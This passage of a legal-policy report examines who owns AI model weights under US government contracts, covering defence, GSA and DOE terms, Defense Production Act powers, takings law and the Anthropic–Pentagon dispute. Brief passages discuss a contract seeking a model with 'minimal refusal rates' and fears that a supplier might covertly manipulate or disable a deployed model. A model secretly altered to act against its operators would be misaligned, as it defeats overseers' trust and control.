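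- the cost and computing time of every training run, including failed ones, and the contract or cost pool that Larkfield charged;
- a family tree showing which earlier weights, code, datasets and model outputs went into each version;
- a note of the reason for each retraining and what changed as a result.

Larkfield should keep these records at least until the six-year period for challenging its restrictions ends. The government can challenge a restriction at any time if it alleges that the restriction was fraudulent.

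The agency needs its own evidence so that it doesn't have to rely on the company's account. Before work begins, it should get the fingerprint of the base weights and a list of the parts the company says it paid for. If the base is too sensitive to hand over, an independent custodian could hold a copy. During the project, the agency should record the value of any computing it provides, every dataset or model it supplies, and every research task it pays for directly. It should also have the right to inspect the training logs and take delivery of the government-funded weights before the company starts training the next version.

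## What have AI companies agreed to so far?

Larkfield is invented, but similar questions have come up in real agreements. In the terms made public so far, most of them drafts or templates, the company keeps its base model. The terms differ mainly on who owns a version the company trains further for the government.

### The defence prototype agreements

In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for logistics, intelligence and military decision-making. The Intercept, a news outlet, sued for the documents with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

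The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, describes the services that the companies promised, but not who owns the prototypes, what licence the department has in them or whether it receives any weights. This is hard to infer because the government blacked out the descriptions of deliverables added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A full list of deliverables would show whether the department gets model files or only the use of a service. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) describes OpenAI's award as a contract for access to its models, which suggests a service, but a news summary is weak evidence of a contract term.

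The reported terms are more detailed on know-how. All four companies agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and to run exercises with them. Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI also places its own engineers with military units to help staff use its system. This gives the department access to experienced people, which no data licence can do, but it does not require those people to write down what they know.

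The department can also give the companies information, including briefings on operations and test datasets built around military tasks. If a company used one of these datasets to improve a model it sells to the public, the standard funding test would give the government no rights in the improved model, so any restriction would have to come from the agreement or from federal policy on government data.

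Some of the released documents may also be drafts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a contract version that called for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. None of the released documents is marked as a draft, so anyone relying on an ownership term in them should first check that it is in the signed agreement.

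The missing terms matter more because of the legal form of these deals. According to the contract database HigherGov, OpenAI's award is an other transaction agreement, so the standard defence data clauses apply only if the parties wrote them in. The usual limits on bargaining don't apply automatically either, so the department could generally accept less than restricted rights in a model, or insist on broad rights in one the company paid to develop.

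A leading AI company probably has more bargaining power than the department in such a negotiation. When the department made OpenAI's award, it committed only $1,999,998, about 1% of the headline value. OpenAI would have had little reason to give up rights in a base model for that amount.

### Models on government networks

In May 2026 the department signed agreements with seven companies to run their models on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over limits on military use. Moving a model onto a classified network changes where it runs and who can access it, but does not by itself change who owns it.

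OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deal to deploy AI systems in classified environments. It lists uses that OpenAI will not allow, such as mass domestic surveillance. Such limits are typical of a licence. A buyer with full title would not need OpenAI's permission, although it could still promise not to use the model in certain ways.

According to SiliconANGLE, the revised agreement allows deployment only in cloud networks. That would keep the weights off drones and other equipment in the field, where an enemy might capture them. This limit does not determine who controls the servers, since a cloud network can belong to the AI company, another contractor or the government.

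OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory puts a model closer to the government's physical control. In January 2025 the company announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use. The announcement did not mention any transfer of title.

A copy of a model on a government supercomputer is useful even if the government doesn't own the model, because the copy can keep running if the company shuts down its own service. Customers who rely on the company's servers would lose access immediately. But staff who can run the local copy may not have permission to inspect its weights, retrain it or copy it to another laboratory. A government that wants to do those things should ask for permission when it negotiates the installation.

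### The government's claim to fine-tuned models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, has proposed a much stronger claim for the government. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, would give the government title to "custom developments". These are changes a company makes to an AI system specifically for the government under the contract, including by training or fine-tuning a model.

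The company would keep the underlying system and its base models. It could use the custom developments only to perform the contract and would have to reserve them for the government. It could not sell them or otherwise benefit from them without written permission.

The standard civilian clause is much less strict than GSA's draft, because it lets the company keep title and sell the same material to others. Under the draft, a company that fine-tuned a model to process benefit claims for a federal agency could not offer that version to a state government.

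The draft divides ownership clearly if the fine-tuning produces a separate add-on file. But if Larkfield retrained every weight, the government would own the new model while Larkfield still owned the base model, which makes up nearly all of it. Larkfield could argue that the government owns only the changes, because the definition excludes earlier intellectual property. The government would then have trouble using those changes after the contract ended, because its licence to the underlying system, though "irrevocable", lasts only for the duration of the contract.

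The government might also never receive a copy of a model it owns. When the contract ends, the company must delete all custom developments from its systems unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The draft requires tools for exporting the government's data, but it does not expressly require the company to hand over fine-tuned weights before deleting them, so the only copy could be destroyed if the agency forgets to ask for it.

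Another problem arises when the contractor builds on another company's model. The draft calls that company a "service provider" and defines it as a company that is not a party to the contract. Yet it has the contractor assign to the government any rights the service provider obtains in government data or in improvements to that data. As *Stanford v. Roche* showed, an organisation cannot pass on title it never acquired, so the contractor would first need its own agreement with the service provider.

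The government would also own everything the system produced for it, including logs and synthetic data. This could conflict with companies' usual terms, such as those OpenAI offers through Carahsoft, a reseller to government agencies, which generally bar customers from using outputs to develop competing models. GSA's clause would override conflicting commercial terms, so an agency could argue that it was free to distil OpenAI's model. OpenAI could reply that owning the outputs does not give the agency permission to use its service to build a rival. The draft does not resolve this, and a company worried about distillation should insist on an explicit rule.

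Under GSA's proposal, the agency and the contractor could revise the intellectual property terms for an individual order, so government ownership would be the default rather than a fixed requirement. Contractors still objected, and Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, from a law firm that advises them, called the ownership of custom developments more alarming than the broad licence to use the system. GSA had planned to add the clause to its main purchasing programme in the next update, but in late March it postponed this and extended the comment period, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

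### What changed in June

GSA published a new draft on 17 June 2026. It narrowed the clause's reach but kept the government's title to custom developments.

| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a large language model will process government data, with exceptions |
| Models customised for the government | Government owns them | Government owns them |
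| Outputs | Government owns them | Government owns them, even if they draw on the contractor's own data |
| Contractor's earlier material | Excluded from custom developments | Also protected as "background data" |
| Refusals based on company policy | Prohibited | Prohibition removed |

The exceptions cover models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to what the agency is buying. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the new draft removes the rule on refusals. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also lets companies withhold trade secrets from the documentation they must provide.

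PSC, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence for the government and better protection for contractors' ownership. It still wanted GSA to narrow the government's claims to data and intellectual property (PSC, 2026).

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, makes the most detailed objections in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It points out that "background data" covers only material that existed before the contract. A dataset that a company develops with its own money halfway through a five-year contract falls outside that definition, even if it has nothing to do with the government's work. This looks like a drafting mistake, and GSA could fix it by adding later private work to the definition.

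The Coalition also objects to the government owning outputs that draw on a contractor's background data. Suppose a firm connects a model to its private library of engineering studies, and the model quotes several pages in a report for an agency. The Coalition fears that the firm would lose ownership of the quoted pages. The draft gives some basis for this fear, because the contractor must also assign its rights in "derivative works" of government data, which includes outputs.

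But the Coalition's remedy goes too far. It would bar the government from owning any content derived from the contractor's earlier intellectual property. If that property includes the model itself, almost every answer derives from it, and the government would own very little. A better rule would let the agency use and share the whole report while the firm kept title to its library.

The Coalition proposes that the government take unlimited rights in custom developments and let the contractor reuse the work. It would also limit the government's claim to items that the contract names as deliverables. Otherwise, it argues, the government could own prompt libraries, workflow templates and general methods that a company uses for many customers. This concern is reasonable, because a company that could never reuse what it learned on a federal job would charge more or avoid federal work.

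GSA has a reason for wanting exclusivity, though. At a listening session in July, its officials said the goal was to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm that covered the meeting. A model fine-tuned on confidential records can sometimes reproduce parts of them, so selling that model to another customer could expose the records. This risk justifies withholding the model from other customers, but not a prompt template that contains no government information. GSA could restrict the model and leave the template unrestricted without taking title to either.

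Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft also requires contractors to pass their duties on to the model's developer and everyone else in the supply chain. PSC calls this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights for anyone to download. A contractor may use such a model without dealing with its developer, and would then have no way to make the developer accept new terms.

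The clause was still a draft when comments closed on 3 August. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether the agency would proceed through a deviation, formal rulemaking or both. A deviation would be faster, but a later administration could drop it more easily than a formal rule.

### The Genesis Mission's menu of options

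The Department of Energy (DOE) gives the parties more choice in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme in which companies, universities and national laboratories build AI models for science and energy. DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of templates from July, lists weights among the items whose ownership the parties must settle. This avoids the dispute over whether weights are software or data.

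Each party owns what it develops alone, and the parties jointly own what they develop together. For fine-tuned models, the template agreement between a laboratory and its partner offers three choices:

- Whoever does the fine-tuning owns the new weights, subject to the licence on the base model.
- The laboratory and the partner own the new weights jointly, subject to the same kind of licence.
- The laboratory owns the model's architecture and training code, and the partner owns the task-specific weights. Each gives the other a free licence for government purposes and for the project.

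Ownership may matter less here than a separate choice about who can deploy the model. Under one option, the partner can deploy the finished model throughout the United States. DOE and the laboratory keep a permanent licence, but for two years after the project ends they may not distribute its nonpublic material outside the government, except to support contractors. The other option gives the deployment rights to DOE and the laboratory's operator, and the partner can share the material only with its own support contractors. Under that option, a company could own the fine-tuned weights but be unable to sell copies to customers.

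Under the template, each side licenses its background material only for the project, and later use requires a separate licence. If a laboratory fine-tunes a company's base model and chooses the first ownership option, it will own weights that it may have no right to run after the project ends. This is the same "Swiss cheese" problem that occurs with defence equipment. To avoid it, the laboratory should negotiate a longer licence before it starts work.

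The parties also choose between open and proprietary terms for data. Under the open terms, the government gets unlimited rights in everything delivered. One template commits both sides to publishing the model, including its weights, under an open-source copyright licence. The conditions of that licence may be hard to enforce because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights.

The proprietary terms give a new model temporary protection. The *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), under which a contractor runs Fermilab, a national physics laboratory, already includes these terms for Genesis Mission subcontracts. A subcontractor can mark data generated in building a model as protected for up to five years, or longer if DOE agrees. During that time, the government and its contractors can use the data but generally cannot publish it. Afterwards, the government gets unlimited rights to the data.

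DOE's protection period resembles the five-year period for mixed-funded work in defence contracts, but it is better for a company on a slow project because it starts when someone first produces the data rather than when the parties sign. A model finished in the third year of a project would still have five years of protection left.

The proprietary clause protects a privately funded base model less well. It provides a protective notice for "limited rights data", which it defines as excluding software. It also defines privately developed software but provides no notice for it, and the government gets unlimited rights in anything delivered without an authorised notice. If base weights count as software, a company that delivered them could therefore lose its protection. A company using DOE's template has a good counterargument, because the main agreement defines limited rights data without excluding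 software and prevails over the appendix. Fermilab's version has no such definition, so a subcontractor should get suitable wording added before it delivers base weights.

For inventions, DOE mostly copied the Bayh-Dole rules into its templates, including march-in rights, although the Act may not require this. The full-length patent clause extends the government's licence to cover developing and sharing AI models for science and engineering. DOE's stricter 2021 manufacturing requirements also apply. A company must manufacture products based on an invention substantially in the United States, and if it doesn't, DOE can demand title to the invention.

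Companies may find the required certificate harder to accept. When a company delivers a model, it must certify that it has sufficient rights in every dataset, software library and pre-trained model behind it, and that using the model as planned does not infringe anyone's copyright. A laboratory that trained a small model on its own measurements could sign this with some confidence, but a company that started from a model trained on much of the public web could not easily do so. It would probably ask to limit the certificate to what it knows after reasonable checks, the standard the main agreement already uses for its general warranty.

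The proprietary terms also restrict foreign access. For two years after the agreement ends, the company needs DOE's written approval before it gives nonpublic data or intellectual property from the project to an entity under foreign ownership or control, even one from an allied country. The restriction does not apply to a free licence to the general public, so a company could need permission to share weights privately with a British partner but not to publish them for free. Other provisions on safety and export controls could still prevent the company from publishing a dangerous model.

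DOE expects to negotiate the details of each award, and the templates do not show which options a particular company accepted. Still, they are evidence that an agency can write workable terms for model weights without waiting for new regulations.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft divided their rights

Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, negotiated a different division of rights. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. The companies define artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

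The companies excluded model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models from the category of research methods, so Microsoft kept its rights in these beyond the earlier date. Under the deal as revised in April 2026, Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

The separate dates make commercial sense. Weights let Microsoft offer customers a model that loses value as better ones appear. Research methods could help Microsoft build better models itself, so OpenAI had more reason to limit Microsoft's rights to them. US data rules don't make this distinction. If a contract pays for both a model and a written account of how the company trained it, the government normally gets the same licence in each, although the account could be worth far more to a competitor.

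However, an end date protects methods less well than weights. Microsoft can delete the weights when its licence expires, but its engineers will still know a training technique they have used for several years. A company that wants to keep a method from a government or a business partner has to limit who learns it.

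## What can a government take without the company's consent?

Suppose Larkfield's contract left the model weights on the company's own servers, and the Defense Department now wants a copy, but Larkfield refuses to sell one. Federal law gives the government wide power to use patented inventions and copyrighted code and pay afterwards, but much less power to obtain a file that the company has kept secret.

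### Buying more rights

The department's simplest course is to pay for the weights, or for a wider licence if it already has a copy. Larkfield can refuse, or ask a high price once the department relies on its model and has no ready substitute. The Stryker's maker was in a similar position when it declined to sell the Army its technical data.

The department has leverage too, since it can make the rights a condition of the next contract. Under an ordinary procurement contract, it can also end the work when it chooses or order changes within the contract's general scope. That limit means the department could hardly turn a contract for online access into a sale of weights. If the company objects, it has to keep working during the dispute. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom require this, and that stopping work would damage the performance record agencies consult when they choose contractors.

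The parties to an other transaction agreement must negotiate their own rules on disputes and termination. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that even under an ordinary contract, a contractor's remedy is usually money, which may arrive months or years later. If the department already held the weights and used them in a way the licence prohibited, Larkfield might recover damages but would struggle to stop the use in time.

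### Using patents and copyrights without permission

Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government and contractors working for it with its authorisation or consent can use any patented invention without a licence. The owner cannot get a court order to stop them, but can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". A similar rule covers copyright. Unlike march-in rights, this power doesn't depend on who funded the invention, and the government needs no special grounds to exercise it.

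The department could therefore hire a rival to build a government model using Larkfield's patented training method. Larkfield would have to sue the government rather than the rival. The same would be true of a copyright claim if the rival copied Larkfield's training code for the project with the government's consent.

Section 1498 also lists a few narrower rights, such as those in new plant varieties and chip layouts, but not trade secrets. This matters because model weights depend mainly on secrecy for protection. In any case, the section only gives permission and does not require a company to hand anything over.

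Trade secret law also gives the company little protection if the government already has the file. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court, does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body. Another statute makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but it does not compensate the owner. Larkfield's main claims would be for breach of contract or for a taking of its property.

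### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Title I contains the power to compel companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the well-established use of that power from more doubtful ones. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but the article gives the government's arguments considerable weight.

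The established use is a priority order, which puts the government ahead of other customers. If Larkfield were short of computing power, it would have to answer the department's requests first. The department would get the same service as other customers, only sooner, and the weights would stay where they were. Agencies regularly use priority orders for defence purchases, including software.

Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. These powers are broadly worded, but governments have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

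Whether the department could use them to get a copy of the weights probably depends on what the company already sells. Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If Larkfield sold only online access, it could argue it does not supply weights to anyone. A company that installs its models on customers' servers would have a weaker argument. Few companies supply their training code or intermediate checkpoints, so the government would have more trouble demanding those.

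Rozenshtein also considers a demand that a company supply a model without its usual limits on use. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the weights do not change. The company would reply that the limits are part of its service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

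An order to retrain a model to remove its safety restrictions would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts are reluctant to find sweeping powers in ambiguous statutes, and the company could argue that the order violated the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help federal investigators unlock an iPhone, but the government relied on a much weaker statute in that case, so it is only a rough guide.

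An order would also bind only the company, and its engineers could still resign.

These powers may no longer be in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill to renew the Defense Production Act, most of which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The bill would extend the Act for five years and add conditions on the use of Title I. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that President Trump invoked the Act on 22 October to support oil production. This suggests that Congress had extended at least part of it, but the order concerned purchasing and finance, so it is little evidence of whether the government can still compel companies.

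### Taking the weights as property

The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but does not authorise the taking. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Some statutes let the government take over factories that refuse military orders in wartime, but Congress wrote them with weapons and supplies in mind. The government would probably need a new law to seize model weights from a company's servers in peacetime.

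A taking is more likely to involve weights that the government already has. For example, a company might submit its model's weights to an agency for safety testing, and the agency might then give them to a competitor.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides for sale. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law protects them. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended largely on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

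- Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it, so there was no taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed to protect them. If EPA broke that guarantee, it could owe compensation.
- After September 1978, an amended law told companies how EPA could use and disclose their data. Monsanto accepted those conditions when it chose to register a pesticide, so it could not claim a taking if EPA kept to them.

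Monsanto could not get a court order to stop EPA from using the data, because it could sue for compensation afterwards. An AI company in the same position would be paid for its loss but would not regain control of its weights.

The decision gives AI companies good reason to read the terms before they send weights to an agency. Larkfield would have a strong claim if it submitted its model under a written promise of secrecy and the agency then published the file. The claim would be weak if the rules had warned that the agency could share the model with other laboratories. MBHB suggests that the government could cite *Monsanto* against Harvard on the same ground. Where a contract covers the point, a court would probably treat the dispute as a breach of contract rather than a taking.

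The government could rely less on notice if it took weights that Larkfield had never submitted. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. The government argued that growers could avoid the rule by planting something else, but the court did not regard selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. Larkfield could argue the same about selling AI models. The government would answer that Larkfield still had its own copy of the weights, unlike the growers, who lost the raisins they handed over.

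### What would frontier weights be worth?

Compensation is usually the property's fair market value at the time of the taking, meaning the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts look at what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. A company would not receive more if its model helped the military win a battle, or if the company objected to how the military used the model.

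Market value is hard to establish because AI companies rarely sell the weights of their best models outright. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is one of the few comparable deals, but it came with an investment of billions of dollars, so the price of the weights is hard to separate from the rest of the deal.

Development cost is easier to document than market value, but the two can differ. Larkfield spent $2 billion on its base model, but a buyer would pay less than that if a competitor could now train an equally good model for $500 million, and more if nobody else could match it.

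A third method estimates the income the company has lost. Suppose Larkfield expected the model to earn $1.5 billion in profit in the first year, $600 million in the second and $150 million in the third, before newer models replaced it. If a court discounted those profits by 20% a year for risk and delay, the model would be worth:

1.5/1.2 + 0.6/1.2² + 0.15/1.2³ ≈ $1.75 billion

Larkfield would lose most of this if the government published the weights. If the government kept the weights secret and ran them only for its own staff, Larkfield could still sell to everyone else. If Larkfield would otherwise have earned $100 million a year from government customers for three years, its loss at the same discount rate would be about $211 million. A court would therefore need to know who could use the copy, for what and for how long.

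Both estimates may be too low, because a competitor that obtained the weights could study or distil them to improve its own future models. Larkfield would have to prove any resulting loss, and courts are wary of awarding speculative profits and often exclude damage to the rest of a business. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) is a partial exception. The Army had temporarily taken over a laundry, and the Supreme Court held that compensation could include the lost value of the laundry's customer routes as well as rent for the building.

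### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They disagreed over how the department was allowed to use Claude. The department already had access to the models and did not claim to own them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed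 to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The government had never before applied that label to a domestic company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

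Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth said the department needed access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael added in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits.

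Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and noted that the department had backed away from that claim. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

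The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the department. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, citing the active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allowed the department to continue removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

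On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by 20 November.

The judges applied different statutes and focused on different points in time. Lin's findings mainly concern a model that Anthropic has already delivered. Fears about Claude's design also apply to the next version, which Anthropic could train to behave differently before delivery, even if it cannot change the installed copy. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and that the government had not explained in its record why this was insufficient. Such tests reduce the risk but may miss behaviour that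 nobody thinks to look for.

Lin and Rozenshtein both saw a contradiction in threatening to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence and as a danger to it. The two positions are somewhat compatible, since a customer has most reason to worry about an untrustworthy supplier when that supplier is hard to replace. But this does not explain why Hegseth also told contractors to end their non-military business with Anthropic.

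### Ownership, copies and dependence

Because Anthropic owned Claude, it could set the licence terms, but it had little practical control over a model after delivering it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change an installed model or shut it down. Anthropic might not have known if the department had ignored the two restrictions.

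The copies installed for the department could therefore keep working without Anthropic's cooperation. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude, and that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Since the copies were already installed, the government would have needed those powers mainly to get permission and technical support.

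The department still depended on Anthropic for improvements, because deployed Claude models do not change on their own and Anthropic has to train their replacements. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a related problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. A government with full title to the weights would still depend on the company in this way unless it could retrain the model itself.

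OpenAI's agreement, announced hours after Hegseth's order against Anthropic, by Tillipman's account permits any lawful use and largely leaves the government to interpret what is lawful. But OpenAI says it controls access to the model and can update the filters that check for prohibited uses. Tillipman thinks the department accepted this deal because it removed the risk that a supplier could disable the model during an operation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's continuing technical control, which appears greater than Anthropic's was over Claude Gov.

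## What did ownership rules do in earlier programmes?

AI contracts are too recent to show how different ownership terms work out over ten or twenty years. Older programmes offer some evidence on who agrees to do government work, what people build with the results and what the public ends up paying. Much of this evidence comes from case studies, and the strongest statistical evidence concerns human genes and Norwegian universities, so applying it to AI requires some care.

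### The two patent clauses of the Second World War

In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush to pay civilian scientists for military research. A year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The committee's first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign them (Gross and Sampat, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, 2022).

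The companies had practical objections. The committee wanted their best researchers, at cost, for work that was often close to the companies' own research. Sometimes the contract paid only for a small change to something the company had already invented. Under the clause, the government could still take the patent, license it to the company's competitors and refuse a licence to the company itself.

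After long negotiations, the committee wrote a second version, known as the "long form" clause. It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and the government an irrevocable, free licence to use it for military and national defence purposes. The committee had wanted a licence for all government uses, but companies would not agree. If a contractor chose not to file for a patent, the government could file instead, but then had to give the contractor a free licence.

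OSRD kept the original "short form" clause for medical research and for projects where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, such as the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Atomic research started under the long form, but OSRD moved it to the short form once a bomb looked possible. These choices caused little argument at the time. Medical researchers generally disapproved of patents, and the government had an obvious reason to control atomic inventions.

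The short form's patent terms may still have discouraged some drug companies from signing formal contracts. OSRD's malaria programme collected information on compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions, but many of the firms never signed one. OSRD let them submit compounds in confidence, and its officials argued over how much to disclose. In this programme, a broad claim to patents seems to have changed how firms took part rather than whether they did.

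Firms sometimes join government programmes even with little prospect of exclusive rights, as they did with penicillin. The molecule was already known, so a producer could expect patents only on manufacturing processes. Companies initially paid for their own production work, partly out of patriotism and partly to keep up with competitors, while government agencies helped them get equipment. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1.

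This history doesn't show how many companies would have refused contracts if OSRD had kept its first clause. The account of the refusals comes largely from Irvin Stewart, OSRD's secretary, and Gross and Sampat warn that officials who wrote about the agency had their own policy aims.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses better data, covering all 2,254 OSRD contracts, with 461 contractors, and the 7,910 inventions and 2,637 patents that came out of them. It compares technologies within US counties before and after the war. Where OSRD's share of a county's 1940s patents in a technology was twice as high, patenting was about 30% higher by 1970, relative to its pre-war level. This estimates the effect of the funding, not of the patent clauses. The records show which patent policy applied to each contract, so a researcher could compare results under the two policies, but any difference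 would be hard to interpret because OSRD chose the clause to suit the work. A university radar laboratory and a company improving its own product would probably have produced different results even under the same clause.

### Do firms stay away when the government asks for more?

After the Second World War, US agencies had different policies on who owned inventions made under their contracts. *The Government Patent Register* (Gross and Sampat, 2024) describes how the Defense Department generally left title with contractors, while the health, agriculture and interior departments generally took it. The Atomic Energy Commission also took title, as its founding law required. These differences lasted until the Bayh-Dole Act and the 1983 presidential memorandum made contractor ownership the usual rule.

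Industry representatives warned that if the government took ownership of patents, companies would turn down contracts or charge more. According to a Senate document, *Patent Policies of Government Departments and Agencies, 1960*, testimony from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, "laid these arguments to rest". Rickover had managed contracts both for the Navy, which left patents with companies, and for the Atomic Energy Commission, which took them.

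Rickover's experience is good evidence that a government can take title to its contractors' inventions and still find capable contractors. But a company that built naval reactors had few other possible buyers for them, so it gave up little by losing the patents. A drug company with a large private market might have refused the same terms.

Harbridge House's *Government Patent Policy Study* (1968), commissioned by a federal committee to examine the effects of patent policy, found this kind of difference. The consulting firm sent out questionnaires on government-funded inventions, mostly ones patented in 1957 and 1962, and received answers on about 60% of them. It also interviewed companies and investigated reported cases of firms hesitating or refusing to work with NIH or the Department of the Interior.

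Companies that relied mainly on government work cared more about their technical reputation than their patents, and seldom refused a contract over patent terms. Firms that relied on patents in commercial markets were more selective. Some took government work only if they could secure title to the resulting inventions. Others kept government work separate from their commercial research, or accepted only projects that could not overlap with that research. A government could therefore contract with such a company without benefiting from its best technology.

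Harbridge House found that companies reacted most sharply when a contract covered patents they already owned, part of their background IP. Companies also complained of a "peephole" effect, in which a small government contract gave the government rights in years of private work. The consultants concluded that patent terms had delayed some programmes and kept some companies from taking part, selectively but at important points.

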